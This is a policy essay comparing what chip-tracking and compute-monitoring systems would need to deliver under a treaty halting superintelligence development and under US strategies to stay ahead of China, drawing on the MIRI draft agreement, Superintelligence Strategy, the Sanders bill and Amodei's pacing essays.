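# Tracking AI chips for a global halt and for national dominance

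## Why both kinds of plan begin with AI chips

AI chips are processors specialised for training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models, and data centres use them by the thousand. Two camps in AI policy want governments to track these chips. Supporters of a halt plan want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide, where superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Supporters of a dominance plan want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and some of them want it to build superintelligence first. No government could carry out both plans at once, but both camps ask for records of where chips are, checks on cloud providers' customers and enforcement of the export controls that limit who may buy chips.

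Two proposals from 2025 recommend similar ways of tracking AI chips for different purposes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from rivalry between states and describes chips as the currency of economic power. It advises governments to keep reliable track of where high-end chips are, monitor shipments and use geolocation features in the hardware. It is only partly a dominance plan, since it also warns that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke sabotage. The US government's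 AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

### Training, inference and the units of computing power

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training creates or changes a model by using chips to process very large amounts of text or other data and adjust the weights step by step. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can often do both, so someone who counts the chips in a building cannot tell from the number alone whether they are used for training or inference.

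Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At half that rate, a thousand H100s would take about 46 days to do as much arithmetic as the DeepSeek-R1 run, ten thousand would take under five days, and a single chip would take more than a century.

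Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, divides the peak number of eight-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from the chips' specifications, and real performance can fall well short of them. MIRI's draft would restrict anything larger than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

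Most developers of leading models rent the chips they use from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell access to them over the internet. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, relied mainly on chips rented from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A chip may be owned in one country, located in a second and used by a customer in a third. A system that records only chips' owners and addresses will not show who is using them.

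### What sets chips apart from code and know-how

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., February 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware. It compares the inputs to AI development: computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and human talent. It reports that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled roughly every six months and grown 350 million-fold in 13 years. Developers bought more compute because larger training runs had reliably produced better models. A government that could see and direct the supply of compute would therefore have some control over who could build the most capable systems. The paper names four properties of compute that make this control feasible.

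Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and it needs a large building, a power connection and permits. The world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of an ordinary data centre does not show whether it holds AI chips.

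Compute is also excludable, meaning a supplier can keep people from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and nobody else can use its capacity while one customer is using it. But once a developer publishes an algorithm or a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

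The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and manufacturers publish how fast each type runs and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Nobody can measure a research team's skill this way, and in a free society the state has few legitimate ways to control where researchers go or what they think about. The fourth is that the supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms controlling steps that newcomers would need many years to reproduce. Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs and the resulting trained model as follows.

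| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These marks are researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the low marks for the trained model explain much of later policy. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips for inference, and thieves or a careless developer can spread it to many users. Controlling hardware works best before a dangerous model exists, while training it still takes thousands of chips.

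The argument also has a weakness, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledged, because compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and a small specialised model may be dangerous without needing a large cluster. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in development methods could make their proposed treaty less effective. If China obtains a few thousand more chips or trains more efficiently, the American lead shrinks but may well survive, whereas one hidden project that needs few enough chips could defeat an entire halt agreement.

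### Where the supply chain narrows

Making an AI chip involves several specialised industries, and some steps have only one to three serious suppliers. The first step is design. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* covers five large designers and reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the group's total. Google shipped 976,000, or about 22%. AMD and Amazon each had about 5%, and the Chinese company Huawei shipped 132,000, just under 3%. Sastry and colleagues had earlier put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors above 90%, but that market excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, so the difference between the two figures does not show a decline.

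Nvidia sends its chip designs to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips under contract. TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, including those for phones and cars. TSMC's position is stronger in the most advanced AI chips, the large majority of which Sastry and colleagues attributed to TSMC alone.

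TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines, according to TechCentral.ie. Nikon and Canon of Japan make only deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technique to print larger patterns. Each EUV machine is about the size of a bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?*. Inside the machine, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin to create the light, and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, which are precise almost to the level of single atoms, direct it onto the wafer. ASML is therefore a nearly absolute bottleneck, and export controls already keep its EUV machines out of China.

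Memory is the remaining bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit in the same package as the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Three firms supply nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the shares are rounded), according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Their ranking is changing quickly. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from South Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The ranking hardly matters for chip tracking, because the same three firms remain and a regulator could ask each of them how much memory it sold and to whom.

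How long the narrow points will last is uncertain. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China has begun mass production of its own immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for 2026. China's EUV prototype has produced no chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the official target is 2028, but that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Jo (2026) reached a similar view in October in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

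Export controls may be speeding up China's work on lithography. In a July 2026 report on Euronext, Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center argued that the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". If she is right, the controls are slowly eroding the concentration of chip manufacturing that both they and a later halt would depend on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the window in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls workable is narrowing, while some mechanisms that a treaty would need are still years from being ready.

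### Why both plans need to know where the chips are

The basic reason both kinds of plan begin with AI chips is that a state must know where the chips are before it can deny them to a rival or verify that nobody is misusing them.

Denial depends on checking where chips go after they are sold. An exporter may lawfully sell a thousand chips to a data centre in a friendly country. If the buyer then ships them to a forbidden user, the officials who approved the sale will learn of it only if someone checks on the chips afterwards. Moving chips to a place or user that the export terms forbid is called diversion. Ansari observes that export controls depend on the ability to verify the end user after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide either ability.

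Verifying a treaty also depends on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors might confirm that every chip at a declared site is used for permitted work, but this gives little assurance if the same government keeps 50,000 more at an undeclared site. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium for this reason. Securing uranium, a single material, allowed states to enforce regulations, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

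However, the two plans do not need to track the same chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a figure that leaves out smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. An American official who wants to slow China can concentrate on Chinese companies' chips, smuggling and rented capacity, whereas an inspector under a global halt would have to begin with the five American companies. Many of their chips stay in American data centres, so American export officials do not review them.

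### Four questions to put to each measure

Two measures with the same name can make different things possible, depending on which chips they cover, who holds the information, what the information reveals, and who can act on it.

Besides specifying the type of chip, a rule may cover only exports, only clusters above a certain size, or only chips sold after a certain date. Any of these limits may suit one purpose but defeat the other. An export agency loses little by ignoring chips in Iowa, but China would be unlikely to accept a halt that left them out.

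A manufacturer, a cloud provider, a national agency or an international body might hold the information. A government can enforce export controls with records it keeps to itself, but a treaty partner needs some way to check those records, because a register that a rival compiles and controls access to gives it no assurance.

Knowing where chips are reveals little about how they are used. Sastry and colleagues point out that a regulator who knows the address and owner of a data centre that rents out its chips still does not know who is training what. To find out, the regulator would have to examine the customers or the work itself, and so would see commercial secrets and private data. Even a bare list of sites is sensitive. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres as ways for one state to stop another's AI project, and a military planner could choose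 targets from a list meant to reassure a treaty partner.

The power to act may mean refusing an export licence, closing a customer's account, sending inspectors or disabling a chip remotely. If Washington alone holds such a power, that is an advantage under a dominance plan but a liability under a halt, because a government that believes a rival could switch off its chips has good reason to buy or build others.

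## What a ban on superintelligence requires

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is the most detailed halt plan. Its fifteen articles would bar each member state from developing superintelligence and require it to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might last until researchers had a years-long record of success in alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

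### The coalition and its limits on training

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. They would be the first and perhaps only members of its Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another member suspects. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check their use and police research. The Council would act only by consensus, and any Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

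Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. But if the Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, a government could apparently veto an inspection of its own data centre. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, both countries must also run independent verification with their own intelligence services, and no member may interfere with verification. This is only a partial remedy, because an intelligence service can photograph a data centre or recruit an informant, but from outside it will rarely learn what the chips are computing.

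The limits on training apply to the total number of operations in a run. The table's last column shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach each limit at half their peak eight-bit rate.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Under 3 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 3 hours to 12 days |
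| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Over 12 days |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | Over 28 hours |

For a run in the middle range, the report must include the training code and the expected FLOP, and the technical body must have supervised access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run on site, according to MIRI. The technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model looks dangerous. It may also authorise some specialised runs, such as those for medical purposes. The lower limit in the last row covers any model that predates the agreement. Without that limit, a developer could take a strong existing model and add ten times as much further training.

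These limits are well below current practice. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum, and MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they consider a limit set too high far worse than one set too low. In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

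### Why the limits count arithmetic when the target is capability

The draft defines superintelligence as a system that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test for that ability before the system exists, and a test afterwards may come too late. Scher and colleagues add that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. But a developer can estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can compare that estimate with the number of chips at the site and the number of days they will run.

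Under the draft, the coalition would therefore presume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent or show that the finished model would have been dangerous.

Governments can enforce the limits because they can trace chips through a few suppliers. The draft would confine every cluster larger than sixteen H100s to monitored sites. At the rate assumed in the table, sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would be of little use for breaking the ban.

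This design works only while existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues concede that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive checks. Governments would need the same controls for a model that could substantially automate AI development, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware.

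That second condition may already be close. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues judged that their draft would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. If governments adopted it at the end of 2026, they would probably also have to restrict some uses of existing models, and inspectors would then have to look more closely at ordinary inference.

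### Why the agreement also restricts research

Developers can achieve more over time within a fixed limit on FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arithmetic needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. To provide the same assurance, governments would have to reduce the size of the largest cluster they leave unmonitored at the same rate. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

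Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the arithmetic required by a factor of about 7.2, according to the same research. That equals nearly two years of average progress. If the arithmetic required fell steadily, inspectors would have warning that the limits were becoming obsolete, but a single discovery might give them none. A third danger is that researchers may find a different way to build AI that needs few specialised chips, in which case monitoring data centres would achieve little.

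The draft therefore restricts research into training methods that would greatly raise the capability of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computing power they need. It also restricts research into more efficient AI chips, methods of manufacturing them, and distributed training, which splits one run across separate groups of chips. A developer could use distributed training to perform a banned run on many groups of fewer than sixteen H100s each. The technical body could require researchers to submit some projects for review and prohibit others.

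Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They believe the restrictions could be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They would also inspect permitted training runs. Runs in the middle range could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would suggest forbidden research.

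The research limits are still the part of the plan that governments would find hardest to check, because a small team working on an algorithm needs no large building or special power supply. The chip limits and the research limits also depend on each other. If secret research succeeds, the coalition must lower its FLOP limits to compensate, and each lasting reduction needs the consent of both leading governments. One of them could refuse because its own scientists had made the discovery.

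### Why declarations and new chips are not enough

A government could begin with the easier step of inviting chip owners to declare their chips, but Scher and colleagues expect that some would refuse. Even if both leading governments took part in good faith, each would suspect the other of hiding chips, and that suspicion could end the agreement. Scher and colleagues therefore conclude that the coalition must search for undeclared chips.

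Another shortcut would be to track only new chips as they leave the factory, since production is growing so fast that they would soon outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. With a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, an unmonitored 1% is 150,000. If the monitored stock grew tenfold, the unmonitored share would fall to about 0.1%, but the same 150,000 chips could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours if their owner connected them in one cluster.

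Remote checks would also depend on locating the chips. Software might one day let a chip report on its own work, but an owner whose location nobody knows could decline to install it. With current technology, inspectors need physical access, so they must first know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues argue for starting to locate them soon, because with each year of delay more chips spread across more sites and governments have more time to build secret facilities.

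### Another treaty draft and an American bill

Scher and colleagues place their plan among several that would prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it, including Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The plan most similar to their draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same FLOP limits and the same limit on unmonitored clusters. It would give states 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find their larger clusters and move them to declared sites.

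The two drafts differ most in who makes the decisions. The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten members that the other parties help to elect. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. This would make inspections stronger, but both governments would have to accept that other countries might outvote them on access to their most valuable data centres. The two-country council in MIRI's later draft looks easier for the United States and China to accept but weaker as a check on either.

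The two drafts also have different rules for approving training runs. In the book's draft, a run in the middle range may go ahead if the agency has not replied within thirty days, though the agency can extend its review. MIRI's version requires the consent of inspectors from both leading countries. Two-thirds of the fifteen-member council could also authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

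On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would impose a permanent national ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

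The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, "advanced" means trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit. After the pause, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

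Unlike MIRI's draft agreement, the bill also regulates capability directly. It lists six "precursor" characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Reason objects that this would outlaw systems already in use, and points out that the bill's sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research. MIRI's draft would leave existing models available.

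*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their proposal, does not mention a chip registry or any other chip tracking. The closest provision commits the United States to pursuing international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Within the United States, the proposal relies on the new department's supervision and on deterrence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

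A national regulator needs less tracking than a treaty body because it can order a domestic company to hand over a model for testing, and prosecutors can pursue executives who lie about it. The US and Chinese governments have no such powers over each other's companies. A national threshold of 10²⁵ operations is still hard to enforce if the only figures come from developers. Without information about chips or cloud customers, the department would have little to check those figures against and might never learn of a developer that had not come forward.

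### States that stay outside

The main objection to any halt is that countries outside it would carry on. The objection is strongest against a pause in one country, and Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries would carry on, and estimated in 2025 that an American halt might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint halt by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

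They reply that a coalition led by the two countries could persuade most states to join and hold back the rest. It could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work, and impose sanctions on states that refused. Under the draft, only members may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The coalition would enforce this with export controls on chips and on the machines that make them. The draft also reserves supervised AI work for members, so an outside state presumably could not rent chips in a member's data centre. If it tried to under a false name, the work would still run at a monitored site.

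This reply is plausible for new chips because the supply chain is concentrated, and with China in the coalition, its chipmakers would not be an alternative source. But two governments could not close the supply chain without the cooperation of at least the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is especially difficult to include because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections there as a precedent. Taiwan has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it regards itself as bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

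Export controls do nothing about chips that an outside state already has, so the coalition would have to put pressure on that state, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, subject to review by the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues recognise that nuclear history is not reassuring. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. That treaty is still valuable because it kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, but a ban on superintelligence has to succeed every time. The coalition might also hesitate to attack a holdout that already had nuclear weapons.

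Members may also leave the coalition after twelve months' notice, during which the coalition can act to ensure that they do not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A government intent on breakout would be unlikely to wait out the notice period. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan that would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using current AI, and accepted that the coalition would have less time to respond to a breakout.

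The larger obstacle for now is that neither leading government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues made the same point in 2025. Roll Call reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. MIRI proposes starting with confidence-building steps.

### What the monitoring system must deliver

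To support a ban of this kind, a chip-monitoring system would have to provide:

- An inventory of existing chips as well as new ones, with so few omissions that nobody could assemble the missing chips into a cluster capable of a banned run.
- Equal coverage of American and Chinese chips, including those that never cross a border and belong to the companies and agencies their governments trust most.
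- Evidence that each government can check for itself.
- A way to tell training from inference and to add up the FLOP of a run, even if the developer divides it into stages or spreads it over several sites. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors must also be able to examine the methods.
- Control over the output of chip factories and over the sale of the machines inside them, so that an outside state cannot build up a new stock.
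- An alarm that sounds when a government shuts out inspectors or moves chips without permission. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours, so waiting for proof of a completed run would be too late.
- Room to tighten the limits. If algorithms keep improving despite the research restrictions, inspectors will have to watch smaller clusters, and if existing models become dangerous to run, they will have to examine inference too.

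## What strategies for outpacing China require

A dominance plan succeeds as long as the United States stays ahead, so its supporters care more about the ratio between American and Chinese computing power than about any fixed limit. Anthropic set out this reasoning in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study in which the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. If these estimates are about right, Chinese developers cannot soon close the gap using Chinese chips, so how fast they catch up depends partly on how many American chips they can buy, smuggle or rent.

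So far the large advantage in chips has produced a much smaller advantage in models, which Anthropic puts at several months or more. The company blames smuggling, rented capacity in foreign data centres, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Other observers suspect that scarcity is pushing Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that finding such methods takes many experiments, which also need chips, so the side with more chips should improve its algorithms faster. That is plausible, but how much chip tracking can achieve depends on which of these factors helps China most. A location check can expose smuggling, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia or collecting a model's answers through false accounts.

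### From guarding secrets to following chips

*Situational Awareness*, the best-known early plan for national dominance in AI, says little about what happens to chips after they are sold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI would match human AI researchers by 2027, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that the first country to have it could gain a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of the work, as it had with the atomic bomb. He worried most about the theft of algorithms and model weights. His main concern about chips was where to build the largest clusters. He wanted them in the United States or close democratic allies, because a host elsewhere might steal the weights or seize the machines.

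Within a year smuggling had become a central concern. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. The range was so wide that officials could not tell whether smuggling was a minor or a major problem, which is a reason to track chips. The same think tank had argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that security features built into the chips could let the government use more targeted controls instead of broad bans.

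The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It recommended that the Commerce Department and White House officials work with industry to explore new and existing location-verification features on advanced chips, to keep the chips out of "countries of concern". It also called for closer work with the intelligence agencies, and for more checks on buyers in countries where diversion is likely and BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has no officer. The plan did not make location checks compulsory, and supporters of tracking have since pressed Congress to do so.

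In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that the country with the most advanced chips can train the best models, and that those models largely determine who controls the rest of the industry. Yet American companies lose track of the chips after exporting them. Dorsey supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, and notes that Nvidia already offers its customers an optional monitoring service.

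Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That would buy about 80,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Going by Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies owned roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an operation of that size could add about a tenth to China's stock. An American strategist would want to stop it but could tolerate missing it. But the same 80,000 chips could, in about three and a half hours, complete a training run that MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid.

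### Keeping chips from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines competition between states with an effort to keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to manufacture more of its own chips, partly because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply. But they reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they expect China to spot the site by satellite and sabotage it. They want the great powers to compete in areas such as chip production and drones, and to accept that more than one of them will have capable AI.

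Under the proposed tracking scheme, called compute security, a seller would apply for an export licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record might be exempt if they report every resale or relocation. Enforcement officers would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there. When an owner declares a chip broken or obsolete, someone would have to verify its disposal to prevent a secret resale.

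Hendrycks and colleagues would use controls in firmware, the software closest to the hardware, in addition to inspections and licences. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays and shut down if it had crossed a forbidden border. It could also require regular permission to keep working, connect only to approved chips, or block unauthorised model training. They expect these features to reduce the number of working chips smugglers obtain.

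Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim that denying chips limits capability by reporting a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests. This is good evidence about developers who train their own models, but weaker evidence about terrorists, who could run a stolen or openly published model on a few dozen chips. A tracking system aimed at terrorists would therefore have to detect much smaller losses of chips than one aimed at China, as would a system for monitoring a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly pair compute security with better protection of model weights, enough to stop well-resourced terrorists. They argue that keeping out the most capable states could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers in American companies.

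A strategist who wants to hold China back tries to keep chips out of Chinese data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its own chips. They compare this with the American programme that helped to secure Russia's nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Each government would have its own reasons to keep chips from terrorists, so the scheme could work without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Without them, however, neither government could use it to see what the other was doing with its chips.

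### A lead to spend on safety

Some people want the United States to be far ahead of China so that American developers can slow down. Aschenbrenner had already argued that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". Anthropic argues in its 2026 paper that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing.

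Amodei turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies needed more time to make their models safe. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each leading company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and after that, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. However, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party.

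Simple arithmetic shows why this position depends on chips. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and then work at half speed while Chinese developers continue at the old pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. By then the Americans have done six months' worth of work in twelve months, which gives them six extra months for safety. With a two-year lead, they could work at half speed for four years and gain two years. Whatever speed they choose, they cannot gain more time than their initial lead.

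Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of several months would not provide that much time, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028 would. Tighter chip controls are supposed to provide much of the additional lead. This calculation assumes that Chinese developers do not depend on American progress. If they rely heavily on distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

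The September essay therefore calls for both restraint at home and tougher controls abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also supports three bills in the second essay: the MATCH Act on chip-making equipment, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, and the Chip Security Act.

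Amodei shares the concern about losing control of AI that motivates a halt, but his plan needs different information. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He relies on evaluators inside American companies to verify that those companies keep their promises, so his first two steps do not require a count of American chips. Chinese officials would have no part in that arrangement and no obvious reason to trust it. If the third step ever led to binding limits, the two governments would need some of the mutual checks that a halt requires.

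Chinese reactions suggest that third step would be hard. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models, which gives the company a commercial interest but does not make the argument wrong.

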